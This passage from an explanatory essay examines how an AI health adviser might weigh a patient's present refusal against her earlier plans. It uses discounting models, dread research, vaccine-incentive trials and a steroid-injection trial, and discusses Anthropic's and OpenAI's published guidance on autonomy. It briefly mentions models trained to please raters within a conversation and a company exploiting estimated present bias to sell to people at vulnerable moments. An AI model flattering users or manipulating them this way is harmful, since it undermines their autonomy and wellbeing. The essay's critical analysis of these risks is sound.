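Suppose the system assigns equal probability to present bias and a dislike of needles, and patients act as the table predicts nine times in ten. A single refusal doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of patient refuse. If a patient books a month ahead and then cancels, that sequence has probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with present bias and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, with a dislike of needles. The system should then assign 90 per cent probability to present bias. The probability should be lower if she might have heard something alarming during the month, which would produce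 the same behaviour.

A later paper, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), analyses people who make separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It finds that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if they don't choose optimally. Close decisions show where a person's threshold lies. If our patient would accept the injection with a 95 per cent chance of living 30 years but refuse it with a 90 per cent chance, w must be between 0.35 and 0.37, provided the illness is three times as bad for her as the soreness. The paper doesn't analyse sequences of decisions, where preference reversals occur.

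Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of values and planning flaws, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably find the right one. The patient who cancels could be a flawless planner who especially minds pain on the day it happens, and no further data about her choices would rule this out. A designer who calls her β a bias is therefore making a judgment about her welfare, which the program then applies.

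Language models can predict a patient's choices without an explicit model of the patient. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing each time between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

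Cheng and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of surrogate decision makers, the relatives and others who choose for patients who cannot. That comparison is useful for an unconscious patient, but our patient can speak for herself. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more obviously, so it was weakest on close decisions like hers. Even perfect predictions of both the booking and the cancellation would not show which one to respect.

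### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two developers have published documents on how their models should balance a user's wishes against her longer-term good. In *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's "immediate desires", the "final goals" behind them and her right to make decisions about her own life. It also asks Claude to give weight to her long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This test resembles O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run point of view, although Anthropic applies it to reliance rather than to choices in general.

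OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) puts more emphasis on the user's control. OpenAI wants to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that a model may set aside based on context alone, and it prefers to make as many of them guidelines as possible to "avoid being paternalistic". When it introduced an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should give users critical feedback and help them make their own best decisions, without steering them towards an agenda. It also wants a model to point out when a request conflicts with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's decision. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

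OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* list a December 2025 update that added principles for users under 18 and an August 2026 update that dealt partly with relationships between teenagers and assistants. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, from the third-party tracker Releasebot, lists a further update on 29 October 2026 with guidance on human intent, memory and personalization, all of which could affect how a model treats a patient's earlier plans.

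Under either company's approach, an assistant would probably remind our patient why she booked, and then help her cancel. Her choice at that moment would decide what happens, and her longer-term goals would affect only what the assistant tells her first. Anthropic gives no formula for weighing autonomy against wellbeing, and says it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users. Neither company sets a discount rate in these passages, so two assistants could follow the same text and disagree about whether to mention the injection again.

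Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that good intentions of this kind conflict with how developers train models. Human raters compare answers and pick the one they prefer, so a model learns to please people within the conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users could choose a "coach" that challenges them, gives a brief reason based on their own stated goals, and lets them overrule it. The proposal is mainly concerned with personal and emotional advice, but it suits a patient who knows that she tends to cancel. Success would be harder to measure in her case, because the suggested follow-up comes after days or weeks, when she would remember the sore arm but still be 30 years from the illness. A system trained on her answers would also need a forecast of the illness, and someone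 would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Reminders, deposits and persuasion

A reminder is the mildest way for an adviser to support a patient's plan. It helps someone who forgot and leaves her free to refuse. It does little for a patient who remembers the appointment and doesn't want a needle today, and a cancellation link may even make it easier for her to cancel. The system could instead show her the reasons she wrote down when she booked. She has little reason to object that this imposes someone else's values on her, although the designer has still chosen to present her earlier reasons to her when she may feel differently.

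A commitment device penalises people for changing their minds. On the day, our patient thinks the injection does 0.25 units more harm than it prevents, so she will keep the appointment if she would lose a deposit worth slightly more than that to her. Judged by her preferences last month, the deposit gains her the injection's net benefit of 0.07 units. But she may have a good reason to cancel, such as a fever, and would then lose the deposit for nothing. If the chance of having such a reason is above about 21 per cent, she is better off without the deposit. The clinic could refund patients who are ill, but somebody would then have to judge their excuses.

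Naive patients, who most need such a device, see no reason to want one. Someone who only partly understands her own weakness may choose a deposit that is too small. If the deposit is worth 0.2 units to her, she will still cancel and lose both the deposit and the protection.

A deposit cannot replace consent on the day. Some psychiatric patients sign advance directives that authorise treatment during a later episode even if they refuse it at the time, because they expect the illness to take away their capacity to decide. A patient who refuses an injection because she doesn't want a sore arm that morning still has that capacity. The system may hold her to the deposit terms she agreed to, but if she still refuses, it must end the appointment.

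Persuasion is harder to judge because it can look like ordinary advice. Telling the patient that the soreness usually passes within two days gives her a better forecast. Describing the illness in frightening detail may correct a failure of imagination, or it may replace one bias with another. Anderson and colleagues want the model to give its reasons openly, which would rule out methods that work only if she doesn't notice them. They also warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. They accept that making the mode optional doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels still steer people.

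A company could use a system's estimate of a patient's β to predict when she is easiest to influence and sell her something. Even a system designed to help her may mistake a hatred of needles for present bias. Suppose that strong persuasion would work equally well on a patient with either. At a yearly rate of 3.5 per cent, the patient with present bias gains 0.07 units from the injection by her long-run preferences, and the one who hates needles loses 0.13. Persuasion then does more good than harm on average only if the probability of present bias is at least 66 per cent. The system should therefore leave her alone after a single refusal, when the odds are even, but it has some reason to press her after a booking and a cancellation, when the probability is 90 per cent.

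With w at 1, however, the injection would benefit both patients, by 2 and 1.8 units, and the system would have a reason to press everyone who refuses. A designer who counts later harms as much as earlier ones therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop persuading, because the calculation doesn't include one.

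## Whether people discount harms as they discount gains

Most of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from choices that people or pigeons made about gaining money or food. If people discounted pain in the same way, a later pain would always count for less than an immediate one, and they would put off every pain they could. *Social discounting of pain* describes both this prediction and the opposite pattern, in which waiting makes a pain count for more.

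Even with money, people discount losses less steeply than gains, which economists call the sign effect. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked 65 people to imagine a $250 lottery prize and a parking fine, each either now or in a year. On average, winning $250 now was worth as much to them as winning about $337 in a year, but losing $250 now was only as bad as losing $265 in a year. Everyone wanted the prize sooner, but 28 per cent either did not mind when they paid the fine or preferred to pay it at once.

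### Paying more to avoid a later shock

People can put more value on avoiding a later pain than an immediate one. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to avoid a non-lethal electric shock that would come after various delays. On average, they would pay 1.23 times as much to avoid a shock in a year as to avoid one immediately, and 1.84 times as much to avoid one in ten years. Sums of money lost value with delay, as usual.

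Loewenstein's explanation is that people suffer while they wait for a harm. He calls this "dread", and uses "savouring" for the pleasure of looking forward to something. The same students would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for an immediate one.

Nobody in this study received a shock, and paying to avoid one ten years away is odd to imagine. Loewenstein therefore also asked 37 people about an ordinary unpleasant job, though still hypothetically. They said how much they would need to be paid immediately to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average, they asked for $30 to do it within the next week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two people asked for less when the job was a year away.

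### Choosing more pain to avoid the wait

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks to the skin. When they had a choice, some people disliked waiting so much that they took a higher voltage to get the shock over with sooner. Activity in parts of the brain's pain network rose faster in these "extreme dreaders" than in mild dreaders, even when they had no choice. This suggests that the wait itself was unpleasant for them, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of how someone feels.

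Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, tested how dread depends on the length of the wait. They gave 35 people choices between different numbers of painful shocks to the hand, at delays of up to about 15 minutes, and delivered the shocks each person chose. The later option had more shocks in half the choices and fewer in the other half, so someone who cared only about the number of shocks would have chosen it half the time. Excluding two people who did not mind the shocks, participants chose the later option 29 per cent of the time and the more painful option about a third of the time.

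Individual preferences varied widely around the average. Eight people always took the sooner shocks. Of the other 25, 12 tended to want the shocks sooner, four tended to want them later, and seven showed no clear preference. Two preferred sooner shocks when the difference in delay was short, but later ones when it was long.

Story and colleagues also asked 30 people about imaginary dental appointments, set from the same day to 237 days later. The researchers described the pain as a percentage of the worst imaginable dental pain and told participants the timing would not affect their dental health. Fifteen people tended to accept more pain to have the appointment sooner, three preferred to wait, and 12 showed no clear preference.

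In both experiments, the preference for sooner pain grew with delay, but more and more slowly. The choices fitted better with a model in which dread is weak while the pain is distant and rises as it approaches, so an extra day adds very little dread to a long wait. The alternative, in which people add up equally bad days of waiting, would make even a minor pain unbearable if it were far enough away.

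### A formula for dread

Tannira and Bettencourt show how dread can account for the sign effect. Suppose someone discounts at a rate g, and each unit of time spent waiting for a harm is as bad as a fraction κ of the harm itself. If she discounts the dread as well as the harm, the effective weight of a harm after a delay t is

exp(−gt) + (κ/g)(1 − exp(−gt))

The first term is the discounted harm and the second is the discounted dread. At first the weight changes at the rate κ − g, so it falls if κ is below g and rises if κ is above g. As the delay grows, the weight levels off at κ/g.

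Suppose κ is below g: our patient discounts continuously at 5 per cent a year, and each year of waiting for the illness is 2.5 per cent as bad as the illness. Without dread, an illness 30 years away would have a weight of 0.22, so its 3 units would count as 0.67 and she would refuse the injection. With dread, the weight is 0.61 and the illness counts as 1.83, so she accepts. An observer who ignored dread would conclude that she discounts at only 1.6 per cent a year.

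In the next case, κ is above g. The patient has agreed to the injection and only has to choose a date. She discounts at 0.01 per cent a day, or about 3.7 per cent a year, and each day of waiting is 2 per cent as bad as the soreness. An injection in 30 days then counts as 1.6 units of harm, so she would rather have one today, even if it hurt one and a half times as much.

The same figures give implausible results for longer waits. An injection a year away would count as more than 8 units, and the weight would keep rising towards 200. Loewenstein's model avoids this by letting dread fade with distance at a rate separate from the discount rate. If dread is 10 per cent weaker for each extra day before the injection, an injection in 30 days counts as 1.19 units, and dread never adds more than about 0.2. The patient would then prefer an injection today to one at any time in the next five years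 or so. Beyond that, discounting outweighs the dread, and she would prefer the later injection.

Loewenstein thinks this pattern is common with dentists. People put off a visit for as long as they can, but when a card arrives urging them to come in, they ask for the first available appointment. The patient may have wanted the injection either very late or at once all along, and chosen the first appointment because the clinic had ruled out a long delay. A system might take this for a preference reversal.

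His model also predicts that people will hurry to get through harms that are brief and easy to imagine, such as an injection, and put off harms that last. He expects people always to defer losing a leg, which is permanent.

Story and colleagues' best-fitting model gives the same formula as Tannira and Bettencourt's, but from different assumptions. Tannira and Bettencourt assume that dread is equally strong on every day of the wait and that the person discounts the later days. Story and colleagues assume instead that dread grows as the pain approaches and that she does not discount it. If dread grows at rate g, both sets of assumptions give the same weight at every delay, so we cannot tell from her choices today which is true. A nurse would want to know, because if dread grows, most of the distress comes just before the appointment.

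Dread alone does not fully explain the sign effect, because savouring also makes people more willing to wait for gains. If the two were equally strong, people would discount gains as little as losses. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that people dislike waiting for a loss more than they enjoy looking forward to a gain. As a result, nearly everyone wants gains immediately, but people differ on whether they want losses now or later. *Kisses vs. Shocks* (Hardisty and Weber, 2019) claims only that such differences in anticipation partly explain the sign effect.

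### Illness compared with money

People may think about illness differently from pain that lasts a few minutes. In a second study, Hardisty and Weber asked 118 people about money, air quality and health. For a health gain, participants imagined being in poor health and chose between a treatment that would work immediately and one that would start working in a year. For a health loss, they imagined being in full health and chose between a disease that would start now and one that would start in a year.

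On average, participants valued 12 weeks of better health now as much as 21.2 weeks a year later. But they considered 12 weeks of illness now as bad as 11.9 weeks a year later, so on average they did not discount illness. Forty-three per cent either did not discount illness or preferred to have it sooner, compared with 29 per cent for losses of money and 7 per cent for gains in health.

Hardisty and Weber expressed each average as a value of k in the hyperbolic formula. If a designer used these values for the patient's illness, the advice would depend on which questions they came from:

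| Questions used to fit the curve | k per year | Weight after 30 years | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of health | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Gains of money | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Losses of money | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Losses of health | −0.01 | 1.43 | 4.29 |

The injection does 1 unit of harm, so only the last curve favours it. These figures extrapolate from answers about one year to 30 years, and nobody should take them literally. (With k at −0.01, the weight becomes infinite after 100 years.) But they show how much the wording could matter. A system could describe the injection's benefit as avoiding the loss caused by an illness, or as extra healthy weeks, which sound like a gain. Depending on the description, the same patient might appear to care a great deal about her later health or hardly at all.

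The dread formula fits these averages if g can be read from people's answers about gains and people did not savour those gains in advance. For money, κ would then be about 82 per cent of g, which gives light discounting. For illness, κ would be about 102 per cent of g, so people would be almost indifferent on average to when it came.

Gretchen Chapman compared how people discount health and money in a series of studies, including one with Arthur Elstein in 1995. Hardisty and Weber report that she found similar average rates for the two, but a person's rate for one only weakly predicted their rate for the other. People's rates for different sums of money correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, while their rates for money and health correlated at only 0.1 to 0.4. Chapman concluded that people have separate time preferences for health and money.

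Hardisty and Weber think that whether the outcome is a gain or a loss matters more than whether it concerns health or money. In their study, discounting of health gains correlated at 0.35 with discounting of money gains, and discounting of health losses correlated at 0.39 with discounting of money losses. The correlation between discounting of health gains and of health losses was only 0.09. They point out that Chapman's high correlations came from repeating nearly the same question with different amounts and delays, and that most of her studies covered only gains. The criticism seems fair. A system guessing how a patient weighs a future illness would do better to ask her about a future fine than about a future improvement in her health. But with a correlation of 0.39, answers about fines would account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in answers about illness.

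### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most of these studies asked hypothetical questions. Hardisty and Weber cite earlier experiments in which people discounted real and imaginary money similarly, but this does not show that people can predict how they would feel about a disease. Researchers cannot ethically test this by giving volunteers 12 weeks of illness. The experiments with real shocks are reassuring, since many people chose to have real pain sooner, as many did with imaginary pain.

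But those experiments lasted minutes. The patient's wait of 30 years is about a million times as long as the longest delay in Story and colleagues' shock experiment. Someone who dreads a shock 15 minutes away may go for months without thinking about an illness in old age. Loewenstein himself suggests that young people avoid thinking about old age because it is unpleasant. In Hardisty and Weber's third study, 146 people judged 28 days of worse air now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. They discounted the distant harm, but far less than they discounted a gain. Bad air for a month is probably too mild to cause much dread, so the result is weak evidence about serious illness.

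Answers also depend on how researchers ask. In all three of Hardisty and Weber's studies, the order of the questions affected how steeply people discounted. Story and colleagues found that people chose the sooner shocks 74 per cent of the time when the display presented them as an increase in pain, and 67 per cent when it presented them as a reduction from an expected maximum. *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Hardisty and Weber, 2011) compared delaying an outcome with bringing it forward. The difference in discounting between the two disappeared when people listed thoughts in favour of the alternative before thoughts in favour of the default.

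The dissertation compares ways of measuring discount rates among 516 people. Everyone filled in an amount that would make two options equally good, and also chose repeatedly between pairs of options. Half did the tasks in one order and half in the other. The size and order of the options influenced people's choices, but people found choosing easier to understand, and their choices better predicted real behaviour such as smoking. A designer therefore cannot solve the problem of measuring discount rates by asking for an exact figure.

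None of this casts doubt on the sign effect, which appeared in all three of Hardisty and Weber's studies and remained when they excluded everyone who did not discount at all. But the size of any one person's κ remains uncertain, especially for an illness decades away.

### Treating dread as a harm

A system that fitted a discount curve to a patient's choices about money would often be wrong about her attitude to pain. It would predict that she wants an injection as late as possible, and might offer her an appointment in six months when she would gladly have gone that afternoon. Other patients do want to wait, and some do not care, so the system could ask each patient whether she would rather get it over with.

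Dread is one of the harms to count, and it gives no reason to change w. In Loewenstein's model, a person can discount all future experience at a positive rate and still want her pain early, because she then avoids a second harm, the unpleasant wait. A designer who gives later harms the same weight as earlier ones should therefore still count dread. If each year of waiting for the illness were 2.5 per cent as bad as having it, 30 years of dread would add 2.25 units to the 3 that the injection prevents. That figure applies only if the patient knows she will fall ill, and a system that tells her may cause the dread. Some people avoid test results partly for this reason.

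The designer must also avoid counting dread twice. If the system estimates the weight of a future pain from a patient's choices about pain, that weight already includes her dread, so the designer should not add a separate penalty for the wait.

Unlike the soreness, the dread depends on how long the patient waits, which an adviser can change. In the example where dread is weaker when the appointment is further away, moving the appointment from 30 days away to tomorrow spares her about 0.17 units of harm, though the needle hurts just as much. If every day of waiting were equally bad, the move would spare her 0.58 units. The clinic could also shorten the wait by telling her the date later, but she needs time to think before she consents, and some patients want time to arrange their work or find someone to come with them.

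## Injections that hurt now and help later, or the reverse

A vaccination hurts the patient a little today and may benefit her later. A corticosteroid injection, which doctors give for painful joints and tendons, can relieve pain within days but leave the patient worse off months later. A system that gives the future too little weight will therefore recommend too few vaccinations and too many steroid injections.

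### What a vaccine costs and saves

Adults receive the shingles vaccine Shingrix in two doses. Its main trial, which Himal Lal and colleagues published in 2015, included about 15,400 people aged 50 or over. Within a week of an injection, 17 per cent of people given the vaccine reported a reaction bad enough to stop their normal activities, compared with 3 per cent of those given a placebo. These reactions usually passed in a day or two. Over about three years, 6 people in the vaccine group and 210 in the placebo group got shingles, so the vaccine prevented 97 per cent of cases. In a later follow-up, protection was about 80 per cent after eleven years.

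Without the vaccine, about 9 people in 1,000 got shingles each year. Vaccinating 1,000 people causes about 140 extra bad reactions and prevents roughly 8 cases a year, or 80 in ten years. Discounting at 5 per cent a year reduces those 80 cases to the equivalent of 63. The discount rate matters much less here than it did for the illness 30 years away, because the protection begins within weeks.

Present bias can still harm a patient by making her delay a vaccine she wants. Suppose the average reaction, mild soreness included, is as bad as 0.2 days in bed, and shingles is as bad as 30 days. Suppose also that the vaccine saves her 2.4 days over ten years. With a β of 0.7 she counts that saving as 1.7 days, which is more than the 0.2 days for the reaction, so she wants the vaccine. But waiting a month loses only 0.02 days of protection. She counts having the injection today as 0.2 days, and having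 it next month, with the lost protection included, as 0.7 × 0.22, or 0.15. She would prefer any delay of less than about four months to having the injection today, and if she is naive about her bias she may postpone it every time.

On these figures, present bias leads people to delay a vaccine they want. They would refuse it outright only if β were below about 0.08.

### Whether impatient people miss vaccinations

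If impatience explains missed vaccinations, people who discount steeply should miss more of them. Chapman and Coups (1999), in *Time Preferences and Preventive Health Behavior*, tested this on 412 employees whose company offered free flu vaccinations at work. Employees who were more patient about money were more likely to have accepted, with an odds ratio of 2.38, which Chapman and Coups call a small relationship. Patience about health made no difference. Belief that the vaccine worked predicted acceptance better than either kind of patience.

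The vaccine was free and a short walk away, so impatient people had little reason to skip it. But Chapman (2001) and her colleagues then ran three more studies, reported in *Value for the Future and Preventive Health Behavior*, and found little or no relationship between how people valued the future and whether they got flu vaccines or took medicines for blood pressure and cholesterol. The choice of questions may partly explain this, since people's answers about gains are a poor guide to how they treat losses such as a sore arm.

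None of this separates present bias from a high constant discount rate. Nuscheler and Roeder (2016), in *To Vaccinate or to Procrastinate?*, tried to separate them using a representative German survey from the 2010–11 flu season. People with present bias were no less likely to get vaccinated than people who discounted at a constant rate. Among those with a constant rate, more patient people were less likely to get vaccinated, the opposite of what one would expect. Time preference did not predict vaccination among women. Well-informed people of both sexes were much more likely to get vaccinated.

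Two years earlier, a working paper by Nuscheler and Roeder (2014) on the same flu season had reported that men with present bias did procrastinate. It recommended making people more aware of their distorted time preferences, whereas the published article recommended focusing on clear information about flu and the vaccine. A result that changes this much between drafts is probably not robust. The survey also measured time preference with delays of one, ten and eleven years, which are very long for detecting reluctance to have a sore arm the same day.

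The largest study so far, *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake* (Attema, Antonini and colleagues, 2025), also provides evidence against present bias. It surveyed 50,242 adults in 22 countries. Respondents chose between sums of money now and later, then between the same sums with both payments delayed by three more months. Someone with present bias should be more patient in the second set of choices. The median β was exactly 1 in every country, which means no bias, and β did not differ significantly between people who had and had not had a COVID-19 vaccine.

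About 5 per cent of the sample were hesitant, meaning they might accept a vaccine once they knew more about it. They discounted the future more steeply than people who had accepted one. The 9 per cent who refused outright seemed if anything more patient, though only their answers about hypothetical vaccines showed this clearly. Attema and colleagues suggest that refusers may be thinking about harm the vaccine might do years later. If so, telling refusers to give the future more weight would make them more reluctant to accept it.

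These differences are small. In the estimates that adjust for country, someone with a discount rate of 60 per cent has about 11 per cent higher odds of being hesitant than someone with a rate of 20 per cent. Before that adjustment, time preferences explained almost none of the variation in who got vaccinated.

Other COVID-19 studies disagree with one another. Attema and colleagues cite work from Canada, Japan and a group of 13 countries in which unvaccinated people discounted more. They also cite a second Japanese survey, with about 10,000 participants, in which time preference was not decisive, and a French study in which people who discounted more were more likely to be vaccinated. In 2021 vaccination could bring immediate access to restaurants and travel, so impatient people had a reason to get it quickly.

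Time preference is clearer when people compare vaccines by how long protection lasts. In *Behavioral Differences in the Preference for Hepatitis B Virus Vaccination*, adults with lower discount rates cared more about whether protection lasted 20 years. This fits the ordinary theory, but the choices were hypothetical, and some discounting is enough to explain the result without present bias.

### Lentils, cash and text messages

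Experiments that change what happens on the day of the injection give stronger evidence about what gets people vaccinated. *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in 134 villages in Udaipur district, Rajasthan. A child there needed at least five visits to complete the standard course, and on any workday 45 per cent of the nurses responsible were absent from their health centres. In 30 randomly chosen villages, a charity held a reliable monthly immunisation camp. In another 30, it held the same camps and gave parents a kilo of lentils at each visit, worth about three-quarters of a day's wage, and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course.

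About 18 months later, 6 per cent of children aged one to three in the remaining villages had completed the course. The figure was 18 per cent with the camps alone and 39 per cent with the camps and lentils. The lentils also made the programme cheaper, at about $28 for each fully immunised child instead of $56, because the staff had to be there for three hours however few children came. (The article's abstract swaps the two costs. J-PAL's *Improving Immunization Rates Through Regular Camps and Incentives in India*, a summary from the research centre that ran the trial, has them the right way round.)

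The lentils kept families coming who would otherwise have stopped after two or three injections. Around three-quarters of children had at least one injection whether or not the camp gave out food. Banerjee and colleagues infer that these parents had no strong objection to vaccines but kept putting off a slightly inconvenient errand, and that the lentils turned a small "minus" into a small "plus".

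That is close to what the β-δ model predicts. The naive patient in the running example, with a β of 0.7, puts off her injection because she loses only 0.05 units of protection by waiting a day. A reward she can collect whenever she comes must be worth at least 0.88 units to get her there today, which is nearly as much as the soreness. A reward that expires tonight needs to be worth only 0.27 units, so by this reasoning a clinic with a small budget should set a deadline.

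In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) offered some of their 8,286 Swedish participants about $24 to have a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible, and checked uptake in official records. The payment raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 per cent. The effect remained after 50 days, so the money had not merely brought forward vaccinations that would have happened soon anyway. In a follow-up of the same people, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, the researchers checked records of the second dose, which was unpaid, and found no sign that the earlier payment had reduced uptake.

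If the payment had worked by overcoming procrastination, it should have narrowed the gap between what people intended and what they did. Without payment, 83.2 per cent intended to have the vaccine within 30 days and 71.6 per cent had it, a gap of 11.6 points. With payment, 87.1 per cent intended to have it and 75.6 per cent did, a gap of 11.5 points. So the money seems to have changed some people's minds, while about as many as before failed to follow through. These are group averages, which could hide some procrastinators whom the money helped. But they fit an ordinary response to a financial incentive at least as well as present bias.

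Paying people to get vaccinated doesn't always work. In *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) studied all 41,548 registered adults in the German city of Ravensburg, apart from a few exclusions. At half the addresses, one resident received a letter offering €20 for getting vaccinated at a public event, and another €20 if more than 900 people came. The offer had no significant effect on recipients. People living with them were slightly less likely to get a booster at the advertised events (1.0 per cent against 1.3 per cent), perhaps because they expected long queues and waited. That difference disappeared when the researchers also counted later events not mentioned in the letters.

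The study could not count people who went to their own doctors, and fewer than 2 per cent of residents came to the advertised events. The city also paid only after the researchers had analysed the data, whereas mothers in Udaipur took their lentils home from the visit. If residents expected a long wait for the money, present bias would have made the offer less attractive.

Reminders are cheaper, and Katherine Milkman and colleagues have compared many of them at once in experiments they call megastudies. In one, published in 2021, they sent 19 kinds of text message to about 47,000 American patients before a doctor's appointment. On average the messages raised flu vaccination by 5 per cent, and the most effective one said that a vaccine was reserved for the patient. In a second, with nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, messages raised uptake by about 2 percentage points, from 29.4 per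 cent. In a third, with more than 3.6 million pharmacy customers, reminders increased COVID-19 boosters by about 1 point within 30 days, and offering a free ride to the pharmacy added nothing.

In Sweden, by contrast, reminders made no detectable difference. Participants there had just answered a survey about vaccination during a national campaign, so few can have forgotten to get vaccinated. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also asked some participants to list people who would benefit from their vaccination, or to write arguments for it. Writing arguments raised the share who intended to get vaccinated, but neither exercise significantly raised the share who did.

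### Why a successful payment doesn't prove present bias

Suppose four mothers in one village miss the vaccination camp, and only the first has present bias. She means to go but always prefers next month. The second forgets. The third would lose a morning's pay and thinks the remaining injections are worth slightly less than that. The fourth has heard that the vaccine makes children ill. A kilo of lentils might bring all four, because it gives the first a reward at once, helps the second remember the day, replaces the third's lost pay and compensates the fourth for a risk she believes in.

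Banerjee and colleagues credit the lentils with overcoming procrastination, but they also mention parents who forget, the time and effort of the trip, and the fever a child may have afterwards. They say the charity chose the amount to roughly match the value of a mother's time. Parents also brought children from villages a few kilometres away, where 20 per cent completed the course if the nearest camp gave out lentils and 11 per cent if it didn't. We don't need a theory of self-control to understand why parents would walk that far for a kilo of lentils.

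Reminders are no better as a test. They help people who forget, however those people discount the future, and they may also prompt procrastinators to decide. In *Mobile phone-delivered reminders and incentives to improve childhood immunisation coverage and timeliness*, Gibson, Ochieng and colleagues (2017) separated the effect of payments from that of reminders by randomly assigning Kenyan villages to no messages, text reminders alone, or reminders with a payment of 75 or 200 shillings (roughly $1 and $2.35). Full immunisation was 82 per cent without messages, 86 per cent with reminders, 86 per cent with the smaller payment and 90 per cent with the larger. Only the last was significantly better than no messages. The larger payment therefore probably had an effect that reminders alone did not, but it could have worked by covering the bus fare.

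Distrust may explain why some people need far more than a small payment to accept a vaccine. In April 2021, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would have a COVID-19 vaccine for sums of up to €10,000 (*Payments and freedoms*, 2022). Willingness did not rise significantly until the offer reached €3,250. These answers were hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would in fact accept. Still, hardly anyone would need that much to make up for a sore arm and an hour's wait.

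A better test would vary only the timing of the reward. Half the parents could receive their lentils at the camp, and the other half could receive them a month later. The delay would reduce the value of the lentils by 0.4 per cent for a parent who discounts at a constant 5 per cent a year, and by 30 per cent for one with a β of 0.7. If the late lentils worked nearly as well, present bias could not be the main explanation. If they worked much worse, present bias would be a more likely explanation, although families who are hungry or doubt promises would also prefer food today. Parents asking in advance for a penalty if they missed the camp would also suggest present bias, since a person who merely forgets or dislikes the walk has no use for one.

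A system that advises patients therefore shouldn't read a missed appointment as a sign of a low β. If the clinic is too far away, the system can look for a nearer one. If the patient distrusts the vaccine, she needs an honest account of the evidence, and a deadline would probably make her more suspicious.

### Relief now and a worse elbow later

Corticosteroids reduce inflammation. Doctors inject them for tennis elbow, a painful condition of the tendons on the outside of the elbow, because patients often feel much better within weeks.

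In *Effect of corticosteroid injection, physiotherapy, or both on clinical outcomes in patients* (2013), Coombes, Bisset and colleagues followed 165 adults in Brisbane who had had tennis elbow for more than six weeks. Each received one injection of either a steroid with local anaesthetic or salt water, without being told which. Half of each group also had eight sessions of physiotherapy. The patients rated their own progress for a year, and the researchers counted those who called themselves completely recovered or much improved.

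| Time since start | Steroid | Salt water |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks, without physiotherapy | 71% | 10% |
| 26 weeks, all patients | 55% | 85% |
| 1 year, all patients | 83% | 96% |

Patients injected with the steroid were doing much better after a month than those injected with salt water, but considerably worse after six months. Nearly everyone in the saltwater group recovered within the year, so the steroid mostly interfered with healing that would have happened anyway in the elbow.

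Coombes and colleagues also report that the problem recurred in 54 per cent of steroid patients and 12 per cent of the others. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because only patients who were better at four or eight weeks could count as having a recurrence later, and many more of the steroid patients were better at four weeks. The figures for 26 weeks are a fairer guide, and they still show harm. An earlier trial that Coombes and colleagues cite found a similar pattern, with recurrence in 72 per cent of patients after a steroid injection and 8 per cent after physiotherapy.

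### One elbow under the four views

Suppose a patient with tennis elbow asks a system whether to have the steroid injection, and physiotherapy isn't available. Assume that her chances of recovery match the table, that recovery rates change linearly between its dates, and that nobody has recovered at the start. Assume also that every week without recovery in the first year is equally bad, that nothing after that year matters, and that the pain of the needle is too small to count.

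On these assumptions, the steroid patient is ahead for about 19 weeks, gaining the equivalent of 5.7 weeks of recovery, and behind for the rest of the year, losing the equivalent of 6.7 weeks. On average, the gains come about 8 weeks after the injection and the losses about 35 weeks after it.

| How the system weighs time | Weeks gained | Weeks lost | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later weeks count equally | 5.7 | 6.7 | No steroid |
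| Constant rate of 5% a year | 5.7 | 6.5 | No steroid |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 a year | 5.6 | 6.3 | No steroid |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.58 a year | 5.3 | 4.8 | Steroid |
| Patient's own rate, 10% a year | 5.6 | 6.3 | No steroid |
| Patient's own rate, 50% a year | 5.4 | 5.1 | Steroid |

With a constant discount rate, the system recommends the steroid only if the rate is above about 34 per cent a year, far higher than any public body uses. With hyperbolic discounting, it recommends the steroid only if k is above about 0.33. The table uses a k of 0.58, which is Hardisty and Weber's figure for gains of money. With their figure for losses of money, 0.07, the system would advise against the steroid.

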